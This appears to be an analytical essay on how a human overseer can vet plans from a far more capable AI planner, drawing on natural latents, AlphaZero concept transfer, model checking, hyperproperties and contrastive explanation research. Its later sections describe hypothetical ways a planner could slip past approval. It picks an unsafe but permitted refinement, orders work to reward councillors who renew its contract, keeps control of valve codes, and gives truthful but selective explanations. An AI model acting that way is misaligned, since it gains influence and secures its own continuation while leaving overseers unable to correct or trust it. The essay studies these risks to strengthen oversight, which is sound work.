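1. A planner far more capable than its overseer will find plans that her concepts fit badly or not at all.
2. Some of these plans would do her much more good than any plan she understands.
3. If she allows only plans she understands, she loses that good.
4. If she allows the others, her own concepts can't tell her which of them to approve.
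5. A goal she sets in advance doesn't fill the gap, because the planner may achieve it in ways she would hate and can't foresee, as with the farms. The planner's guess about what she would want doesn't fill it either, because then the planner is deciding, as the Council does.
6. So she gives up either most of the benefit or her guidance.

The word "most" depends on premise 2, and Conitzer has no way to measure how much good is beyond human understanding. He grants that some people might settle for less good than is possible, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

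Premise 4 is also too strong, because an overseer can often judge unfamiliar means by familiar results. Ants that could count might accept the antifungal because more of them survived, and the waterworks head could try chlorine in one street and count the funerals. This works if everything that matters about a plan eventually shows up in terms the overseer understands, and early enough to reverse the plan. One of the memoirs describes a version of this compromise, in which the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the structure of the ant hill. The ants stay safe on Earth while humans fill Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to protect them. But the rule also prevents the ants from living on other planets in slightly different hills, which they might have liked.

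### Ants cannot learn the concepts they lack

Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically feasible and asks only whether anyone should want it. He doesn't claim to have covered every kind, and calls this a shortcoming. His argument concerns only AI that is to people roughly what people are to ants. Many researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as AI that surpasses people in speed or engineering but not in understanding, and their methods may work well for those systems.

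The most important difference between people and ants is that people can learn new concepts. An ant could never be taught to understand infectious disease, but the head of the waterworks in 1800 could have learned about germs from a good teacher with a microscope. Conitzer considers this reply and finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But people escape the dilemma entirely only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and he sees no grounds for confidence about that. He cites quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

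The quantum mechanics example also supports the other side, because physicists who lack a good intuition for the theory can still calculate with it and tell a sound laser design from an unsound one. Approving a plan requires this kind of competence more than intuition. The reply has a different weakness, which is that people can be slow to develop new concepts. They took generations to get from judging water by its smell to testing it for bacteria, and a planner could produce plans that need new concepts much faster than that.

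The ants also had no part in making the humans. Conitzer admits that the analogy fails here but doesn't think this matters for showing what the end state would look like. It does affect how likely that end state is. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AI systems have to understand what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early in their development. A system can understand these words and not care, but it doesn't have the Council's problem of working out the wishes of creatures it can hardly communicate with.

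### Goals whose concepts no longer fit

Suppose somebody does teach the waterworks head about germs. Her goal has always been pure water, by which she meant clear and odorless water, which she took to be the same as wholesome water. She now knows that clear water can kill and that water smelling faintly of chlorine can be safe, but she can't tell from her old goal which of the two to call pure.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The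 agent then has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan. A goal that referred only to the agent's own sensor readings would avoid such crises, because the readings don't depend on any theory. But Peter de Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world itself and the agent might manipulate the readings.

He proposes translating the new ontology into the old one. Let *O*₀ be the old ontology, *O*₁ the new one and *U* the agent's goal, which gives every state in *O*₀ a value. Given a map φ from *O*₁ to *O*₀, the agent can value a new state *x* at *U*(φ(*x*)). The overseer's verdict *g*(*p*(*w*)) has the same form, except that φ may map a state to several old states with different probabilities.

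To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. This result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation.

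De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program searched for the best maps from ten random starting points, and the first three columns below come from the best result. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

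| New square | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map handles the original goal well, but the other goal is harder. In the old corridor, the third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the translation favors the one next to the right end. The designers might have chosen the third square for its distance from the left end, but we can't tell that from the structure of the two models. "Pure" has the same problem, since "clear" and "wholesome" used to coincide and only the person whose goal it is can choose between them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation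 for large ontologies.

### The pointers problem

An overseer can run into this difficulty without changing her ontology. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values refer to latent variables, which are things a person infers using her world model but doesn't observe directly. She values trees and other people's happiness, although she perceives only light and sound. She wants these people, including those she will never meet, to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. But "happiness" is a variable in her model, and it may not correspond exactly to anything in the world. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy. It is unclear what an AI system should do for her if there are no ghosts.

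The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model, and what "correspond" means. A system that uses her model will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that her values refer to.

Asking a person for her preferences doesn't avoid the problem. If the system has her rank pictures of possible worlds, she will overlook a genocide in an obscure country unless the pictures show it, and the system may learn that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict their effects with her own world model, which may lack the concepts to represent them. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker faced with genetic engineering. An overseer who approves plans has the same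 problem, because she is ranking actions.

Wentworth thinks that many latent variables correspond to something in the world. The concept "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different world model could discover the pattern too, because it helps with prediction.

### Conditions under which a concept translates

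*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but their latent variables may be completely different. Alice wants to know whether her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. This is guaranteed if Λ meets two conditions.

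- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two well-separated portions of the gas. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion. Once she knows it, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion doesn't help her predict those in the other.

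The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, which means that it fully explains why the two parts are related. It must therefore capture any information the parts share. Each part determines Alice's natural latent, so that latent is shared information, and Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable must be a function of his in both cases, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

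Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version of the theorem. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the more common side, or about 0.12 bits.

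For a water supply, the theorem guarantees that some concepts translate, but not others. The chlorine level in a well-mixed main is close to a natural latent over samples from two distant taps, so any planner that fully explains how the samples are related must have variables that determine it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that "dirty joint" translates over those taps, because a sample from a tap upstream of the joint may show no trace of it. The concept might translate over two samples taken right beside the joint. Many details that decide whether a plan is safe are local in this way.

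The theorem also suggests how an overseer might notice that she lacks a concept. Suppose a germ in the main makes people in two streets fall ill, and the amount of illness in either street is enough to tell whether the germ is there. If the waterworks head of 1800 doesn't expect the two streets to fall ill together, or has noticed that they do and can't explain it, her model fails one of the theorem's conditions. She can look for unexplained patterns like this without knowing what the missing concept is. But she may have a wrong explanation, such as bad air. Her variable "bad air" could match the presence of the germ perfectly in both streets and still mislead her about chlorine, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the observations that the two models agree on.

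Natural latents don't always exist. Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a planner that could translate an overseer's concepts would use them to choose its plans.

### Whether a planner's concepts will resemble people's

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds in the same environment will form much the same high-level concepts. Wentworth expects it to hold for most human concepts. As evidence, he and Lorell mention that small children learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have singled out most of its possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have also found many human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks that nobody designed to contain them.

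Chess provides a cleaner test. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have copied human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of these concepts can nevertheless be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. This is good evidence for convergence, but in chess people and machines share the rules, the board and the goal, and an overseer can't count on sharing that much with a machine elsewhere.

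Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is much more pessimistic than Wentworth. Wentworth tries to trace their differences to a single source in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives this view a probability of perhaps 10–20%. If it were true, he would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable, because people could not reliably express any instruction in the system's own terms. For example, a system with the goal of keeping "humans" around would apply its own version of the category, and might replace us with something that fits it but takes fewer resources to maintain.

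A commenter objected that a highly capable system could learn to reason in human concepts whenever it had to, just as a physicist who knows relativity can still answer a school question about mechanics. Wentworth, arguing for a position he doesn't hold, replied with the example of a system that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam without thinking about the subject, by simulating the examiner and producing whatever marks on paper led to a high grade. People could get correct answers from such a system, but its goals would still be in terms of quantum fields. If someone told it to improve a company in ways people would accept, its versions of "company" and "accept" might differ from ours in any situation unlike those in its training.

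Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts used purely for prediction, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in reflective concepts, which depend on how the thinker works. One of his examples of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", since ease is not a feature of the environment and an AI may have nothing like effort. He also counts human values as reflective concepts.

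Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, disagreed about values. He argued that people behave roughly as if they were pursuing goals, so representing those goals is an efficient way for a system to predict them. A different commenter replied that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq thought a good predictor would represent both, since people's ideas about themselves affect what they do. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which of the two a planner should serve.

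Yudkowsky suspected that the larger disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal, even when its ontology contains a good match for that goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't trust those methods to do it either. They still disagree about how far a machine's ontology overlaps with human concepts. The overlap may cover some of an overseer's questions and not others. If Yudkowsky is right about where it ends, the overseer and her planner will mean the same thing by "chlorine level" but perhaps not by "a repair that the department can easily maintain".

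### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

AlphaZero also provides the best direct evidence on whether people can learn concepts that a machine has and they lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted such concepts from the system and taught them to four of the world's best chess players.

They represent a concept as a direction *v* in the space of the network's internal activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations and chooses one. Write *z*⁺ for the activations at a given step of the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers look for the simplest *v* for which

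*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

so that *v* measures something the chosen line has more of. (They reverse the inequality for things AlphaZero is trying to avoid.) To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the directions the researchers found were not useful because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. So the researchers tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these were no easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of games between human grandmasters.

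Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
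| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle closely resembles the overseer's problem. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, which provokes Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. "Bishop on e3" is a fair description of both plans, but it omits the pawn's advance, which determines whether the sacrifice works. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

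Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Four people is a very small sample, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The first round might have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. All four received the teaching, so there was no comparison group to show how much players would have improved without it. The study used only concepts that a neural network had been able to learn, which may have favoured the ones that are easiest to teach.

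*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It also reports that in the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they fell back on familiar strategies. One player solved a puzzle before the teaching but failed a related one afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to the pawn. An overseer needs to know a concept and also to give it the right weight, which is a separate skill.

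### Words for new concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from puzzles without being told which concept each puzzle belonged to, and the method produces no written descriptions. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts but warn that they may not have captured their depth. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. As a first step, they calculated how the new concepts relate to ones that already have names. The concept behind the bishop move, for example, is connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

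Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people and machines that want to communicate could choose such terms by finding parts of the world over which natural latents exist and naming those latents. Both sides' concepts would then translate, at least in principle. This approach suits things like temperature, which leave the same trace in many places. It is less clearly suited to AlphaZero's concepts, which appear only in certain positions and which players recognise by what they make possible many moves later.

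An overseer needs words for her concepts because she has to explain them to other people. The head of a water department has to write a question on an approval form, justify a refusal to the town council and train her successor, whereas a grandmaster only has to find the next move and can use a concept he can't name. A new concept may also make an overseer reconsider what she wants, as the waterworks head did with "pure", while a chess player who learns one still wants to win. He can check what he has learned against AlphaZero's moves, which are trustworthy because the system plays far better than he does, but the planner that could check the overseer's answers is the one whose plan she is supposed to be judging.

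## Checking every way an approved plan could be carried out

Once the head of the water department knows about disinfection and valve codes, she can ask for a plan that covers both. But any plan she signs will still leave most details open. "Replace the broken pipe at the junction" doesn't specify which truck brings the pipe, in what order the crew tightens the bolts, or when anyone applies disinfectant. Each detailed way of carrying out the plan is called a refinement, and by signing, she permits all of them. She can treat the coarse plan as the set of its refinements and ask whether that set contains anything she would refuse.

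Suppose there are three refinements, one of them unsafe.

| Refinement | What the crew does | Main running afterwards | Water safe | Crew hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | disinfects the pipe, then fits it | yes | yes | 30 |
| *r*₂ | fits the pipe, then disinfects it in the trench | yes | yes | 28 |
| *r*₃ | fits the pipe straight from the truck | yes | no | 24 |

### What a sound abstraction guarantees

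Planning researchers connect coarse plans with detailed ones through a *refinement mapping*. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, describe a mapping *m* with two parts. It takes each coarse action to a small program of detailed actions, which may contain choices, and it takes each coarse fact to a condition on the detailed state. For the repair, with a semicolon for "then" and a bar for "or", it might include

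*m*(replace pipe) = dig ; (disinfect ; fit | fit ; disinfect | fit) ; open valves

*m*(main running) = valves open and pressure normal

Now take a coarse and a detailed description of the available actions, each of which specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. The coarse one is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one if, roughly, the two match step by step:

- Matching states agree about every coarse fact.
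- If a coarse action is possible, some detailed version of it can run to completion and end in a matching state.
- If a detailed version can run to completion, the coarse action is possible and its result matches.

With a sound abstraction, if a coarse plan provably reaches its goal, then some refinement of it provably reaches that goal as translated by *m*. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) also defines a *complete* abstraction, with which a coarse plan provably reaches its goal if some refinement of it provably reaches the translated goal.

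A planner needs soundness so that it can search among a few coarse actions and fill in the details later, knowing that some way of filling them in will work. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key, too many for anyone to plan one by one.

The guarantee gives an overseer much less, because it requires only that *some* refinement works. If she adds safe water to the goal, *r*₁ alone meets the guarantee, and would still meet it if the plan had 1,000 refinements and the other 999 made the town ill.

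Soundness guarantees more about facts that the coarse description already includes. Every refinement that runs to completion must leave the same coarse facts true, and all three repairs leave the main running. But the description doesn't yet include "water safe". If she adds it, the abstraction stops being sound, because "replace pipe" has one result in the coarse description while its refinements now have two. She would have to split "replace pipe" into two coarse actions, one with disinfection and one without.

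### Who chooses the refinement

Whether it is enough for some refinement to be safe depends on who picks the refinement. Computer scientists call the two extremes *demonic* and *angelic* choice. *Refinement*, an overview of how programmers develop programs from specifications, illustrates them with a short program that sets *x* to either 1 or 2, then carries on if *x* is 1 and fails if *x* is 2. Under demonic choice, nothing rules out the bad value, and the theory treats the whole program as one that fails. Under angelic choice, the most suitable value is always selected, so *x* is 1 and the program never fails.

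Write *R*(*P*) for the set of refinements of a plan *P*. The two corresponding tests for safety are

angelic: *P* passes if **some** *r* in *R*(*P*) is safe

demonic: *P* passes if **every** *r* in *R*(*P*) is safe

The repair passes the angelic test because of *r*₁ and fails the demonic one because of *r*₃.

The Berkeley thesis uses an angelic reading of coarse actions. This makes sense for an agent that plans its own work, since it will later choose the details itself to suit its goal. When one party plans and another approves, the same choice can be angelic for the planner's goal but demonic for the overseer's. A planner that wants to save crew hours will pick *r*₃, which takes 24 hours instead of 28 or 30.

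The demonic test is too strict for choices that the overseer's own side will make. If her staff may inspect the pipe before the valves open, she can count on them to use that power well. She then needs a policy for them that keeps the water safe whatever the planner chooses. Having such a policy is what it means to be able to "ensure" an event in a Cartesian frame. If a plan has one bad refinement, she can narrow it instead of rejecting it. For example, she can approve "replace the pipe and disinfect it before opening the valves", whose only refinements are *r*₁ and *r*₂.

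She can check three refinements by reading them. But a repair with ten steps and three ways of doing each has 59,049 refinements, and checking a large sample wouldn't rule out a bad one among the rest. It would be enough to show that everything is safe in a larger set that is easier to describe and contains every refinement, perhaps along with some impossible ones.

### Adding only the distinctions that matter

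Engineers who check computer hardware face the same problem. A *model checker* is a program that examines every possible run of a system to see whether any run breaks a stated rule. A system described by twenty yes-or-no details can have over a million states, so engineers merge states. For a long time they chose by hand which ones to merge. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the choice in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

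An abstraction here is a surjective map *h* from detailed states to coarse ones, the same kind of object as the overseer's map *p*. The coarse model can move from one coarse state to another whenever *at least one* detailed state that *h* maps to the first can move to at least one that *h* maps to the second. The coarse model is therefore an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes every run of the real system and usually some that the real system cannot produce.

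That makes a verdict of "safe" trustworthy. Applying *h* to each state of a real run gives a run of the coarse model, because each real step becomes a step that the coarse model allows. So if no coarse run breaks the rule, no real run does. This argument works for rules about all possible runs. It requires every basic statement in the rule to be true of all the states in a fibre or of none, which is the fibre condition applied to one rule.

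A verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, checked against the rule that it must always eventually turn red again. Suppose *h* merges green and yellow into "go". Since green leads to yellow, the coarse model can move from "go" to "go", so it can break the rule by staying on "go" for ever, which the real light cannot do.

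Their procedure uses each false alarm to decide which distinction to add.

1. Build a first coarse model from the conditions that appear in the program and in the rule. In one example, two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, but the program only ever asks whether they are equal, whether the first is smaller and whether the second is 2. The nine combinations then fall into five groups.
2. Check the coarse model. If no run breaks the rule, stop, because the real system is safe.
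3. Otherwise, take a coarse run that breaks the rule and follow it in detail, keeping track of which detailed states the system could really be in at each step. If it can reach the end, the fault is real, so report it and stop.
4. If the real system can't follow the run to the end, find where it gets stuck. Split the coarse state at that point so that the false alarm disappears, and go back to step 2.

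Another of their examples shows how the split works. Twelve detailed states form four groups of three, and the coarse model has a run through all four groups. In the detailed model, a system following that run can enter the third group only at state 9, which doesn't lead to the fourth. State 7, also in the third group, does lead to the fourth, but no real run reaches it. The false alarm arose because the coarse model treats 7 and 9 as the same state, so the procedure separates them.

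The same procedure can be applied to the narrower repair plan, with the rule that unsafe water must never run. The coarse states are "main broken", "ready to open the valves", "safe water running" and "unsafe water running". The "ready" state includes cases where the pipe is dirty, so the coarse model has a run that ends in unsafe water. Tracing that run in detail shows that under this plan the crew reaches "ready" only with a disinfected pipe, so the alarm is false. The procedure then splits "ready" into "ready, disinfected" and "ready, not disinfected". On the second check, the plan never reaches "ready, not disinfected", so the verdict is "safe". The overseer has had to consider only one new distinction, and none about trucks or bolts. For the original plan, step 3 would have found *r*₃ and reported it.

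The process always ends, at least for rules whose violations consist of a path or a loop, because a finite number of states can only be split so many times. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of distinctions is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. They use a shortcut that sometimes splits states more than necessary.

The method found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two existing model checkers had failed to handle. It did so after coarsening 144 of about 350 variables and refining the result three times. On a model of a PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer, the method cut the checking time from 2,343 seconds to 546. It hardly changed the time for two designs that already took less than a second to check.

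The water department's own coarse model errs in the opposite direction by leaving out things that can happen, because the overseer built it from repairs by human crews who always disinfected the pipe. She can trust such a model when it shows a fault, but not when it shows none. To get an over-approximation, she would have to include every result that any refinement could have, even results she has never seen.

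The procedure also checks only for violations of the rule it is given. If the rule is about safe water, the procedure need not distinguish states in which the department holds the valve codes from states in which the planner does. It would correctly pass a plan in which the planner keeps the codes, because that doesn't violate the rule.

### Guarantees that a permitted refinement can break

So far, each rule has applied to one run at a time. To know what a plan reveals, or whom it gives influence, an overseer has to compare runs. In such cases, even a careful narrowing of an approved plan can do harm.

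Computer scientists call the record of one run a *trace* and often represent a system by the set of all its traces. One system refines another if its traces are a subset of the other's. A rule such as "never open the valves before disinfecting" survives refinement, because if every trace in a set obeys it, so does every trace in a subset. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why many security guarantees don't survive refinement. They require that the system could have behaved differently, and refinement can remove those alternatives.

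In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give an example of a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying which.

| System | Possible outputs if the secret is 0 | Possible outputs if the secret is 1 | Does the output reveal the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | no |
| Refinement that always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Refinement that always outputs the secret | 0 | 1 | yes |

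The specification permits every run of the last system, so a reviewer who examined the runs one by one would find nothing wrong. The leak is in the pattern across runs. McLean stresses that an implementer need not add new detail to create such a leak. Removing some of the permitted outputs is enough.

In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, an ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system *T* satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A *hyperproperty* **H** is a set of acceptable systems, and *T* satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. If *T*′ ⊆ *T*, then *T* ⊆ *P* implies *T*′ ⊆ *P*, but *T* ∈ **H** does not imply *T*′ ∈ **H**. Because refinement removes traces, it is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that still hold whenever traces are removed.

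A limit on an average can hold across all the permitted ways of carrying out a plan but fail for the way someone chooses. Suppose a contract permits repairs that take three, four or eight days and promises a mean of at most five days over all of them. The mean of the three options is five, but a contractor who only ever uses the eight-day method breaks the promise, even though the contract permits every repair.

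McLean's examples include guarantees about influence as well as secrecy. In one, a system receives a set of numbers and returns them in some order. To protect senior users from interference, its owners may require that junior users' entries never affect the order senior users see. A system that can return any order, whatever junior users enter, meets this requirement, but a refinement in which their entries determine the order does not.

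None of these authors discusses the approval of AI plans, but the same problem can arise there. Suppose the repair plan lets the crew reopen the streets in any order, and the overseer has checked that every order is safe. A planner could always begin with the streets of councillors who voted to renew its contract. Each reopening would follow the plan, and the planner would gain influence over the council. To notice this, the overseer would have to compare what happened after different votes. Similarly, if a plan allows the department either to renew the planner's contract or to end it, a system in which the department always renews is a refinement of that plan. A set of traces alone doesn't record who chose the renewal.

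A checker can still test some of these guarantees. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if *k* traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation, the checker can run *k* copies of the system side by side and test an ordinary rule on the combination. For the secret bit, it would run one copy with the secret at 0 and another with it at 1, and check that both give the same output. This takes a lot of computation, since two copies of a system with 1,000 states have a million states together. It also doesn't work for guarantees that require certain alternatives to exist, because no finite set of traces can show that an alternative is missing.

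Another approach is to permit fewer refinements. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, tracks every value of a secret that an attacker must still consider possible. A program then counts as a refinement only if each of its possible results leaves the attacker at least as uncertain as a matching result of the specification would. Under the classical definition, a secret that could be 0 or 1 may be refined to one that is always 0, which reveals it. Morgan's definition forbids this. An overseer can impose a similar restriction in words by approving "any order, chosen without regard to how anyone voted" instead of "any order".

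### The least detail that answers a question

Model checking produces a verdict, but an overseer may also want to know why the planner prefers its plan to one she had in mind. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) presents a method for answering that question with as little detail as possible.

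Sreedharan and colleagues treat the user's model of the task as an abstraction of the planner's. A detailed state *s* is the set of facts that are true in it, and Λ is the set of facts missing from the user's model, so she sees *s* without the facts in Λ. Her model also omits those facts from the conditions for each action. It is therefore an over-approximation, in which every plan that really works still works, but so do some plans that really fail. When she asks "why not do this instead?", she is proposing one of the plans that really fail, which they call a *foil*.

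In one example, a rover on Mars drives back to its lander before it collects a rock sample. A newcomer in mission control asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock, and is told that sampling requires a battery above 75%, so the rover has to recharge at the lander first. An engineer who already knows about the battery asks why the rover doesn't recharge from its solar panels on the way. She only needs to be told that the panels aren't active, which the newcomer doesn't need to know.

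The planner isn't given the facts a user is missing, but her question narrows the possibilities. If five facts might be missing, there are 32 possible models of the task, and hers must be one in which her foils work. The method takes the coarsest models in which they work and looks for facts that would make the foils fail in all of them. Any explanation that succeeds in those models also succeeds in every more detailed model, so it succeeds in hers.

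1. For each fact that might be missing, work out which foils fail once the user knows it.
2. Choose the fact with the lowest cost per foil ruled out, where the cost is the number of changes it makes to her model.
3. Cross off the foils it rules out, and repeat until none is left.

Suppose the head of the water department proposes three quicker repairs, A, B and C, and doesn't know three facts.

| Missing fact | Cost | Foils it rules out | Cost per foil at the start | Cost per foil after the first choice |
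|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe needs disinfecting | 2 | A and B | 1 | – |
| A gas line runs under Elm Street | 3 | C | 3 | 3 |
| Trenches in clay need bracing | 5 | B and C | 2.5 | 5 |

The method chooses the disinfection first and then the gas line, at a total cost of 5, so she doesn't have to learn the engineering of clay trenches. Finding the lowest-cost explanation is as hard as the set-cover problem, a standard problem with no known fast solution. The step-by-step method finds an explanation whose cost is at most about ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of foils that a single fact rules out.

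On five standard planning problems, with four foils at a time, the best explanations needed only about two facts on average. On the satellite problem, the step-by-step method found explanations that scored 1.4% worse than the best ones, but it took 68% less time.

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people find coarse explanations easier to use. They had 28 students play a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player first had to turn on a switch, but nobody told the students this or what any action required. After each invalid move, half of the students saw an explanation based on the full model of the game, and the other half saw one based on a coarser model.

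| | Full model | Coarser model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Reported workload, on a 20-point scale | 10.15 | 8.43 |
| Contribution of mental demand to the workload | 2.90 | 1.41 |

The sample was small, with fourteen students per group. To keep waiting times equal, the researchers chose the level of detail from a condition that the failed move had violated, instead of running the search for the best explanation. The study therefore supports coarse explanations in general more than it supports using that search to choose them. It also measured how fast people completed their own task, whereas an overseer has to notice what is wrong with someone else's.

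The larger problem for oversight is that the method only answers the user's objections. It finds the true facts that take the least explaining and make her alternatives fail, and those facts may reveal nothing about faults in the plan itself. A planner that intends to keep the valve codes could truthfully explain the disinfection and the gas line, and she would have no questions left. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) warns that a system can use the same models of what a person believes to obscure its goals or lie to her.

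She can still benefit from the method if she chooses her foils well. For example, she might ask, "Why not the same repair, with our own staff resetting the codes at the end?" If that plan works even in the most detailed model, no true fact can rule it out, so the planner's failure to explain is informative. But she can only ask this question if she has already thought of the codes.

### Models that somebody has to write

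These methods all start from an explicit, detailed model. Clarke and colleagues had the processor's design in a formal language, and Sreedharan and colleagues had a list of every fact and action in the task. Nobody has such a list for a town's water system, with its soil, its crews and its council. If the planner supplies the model, any detail the planner leaves out will be missing from every check. A planner whose knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network may not be able to supply such a model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati point out that explanations need a vocabulary that people and machines share, and that many modern systems form internal representations that don't translate directly into human terms.

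A model checker also needs a precise rule. To turn "the water must be safe" into one, somebody has to decide which measurements count as safe. A rule about influence over the council would be far harder to write.

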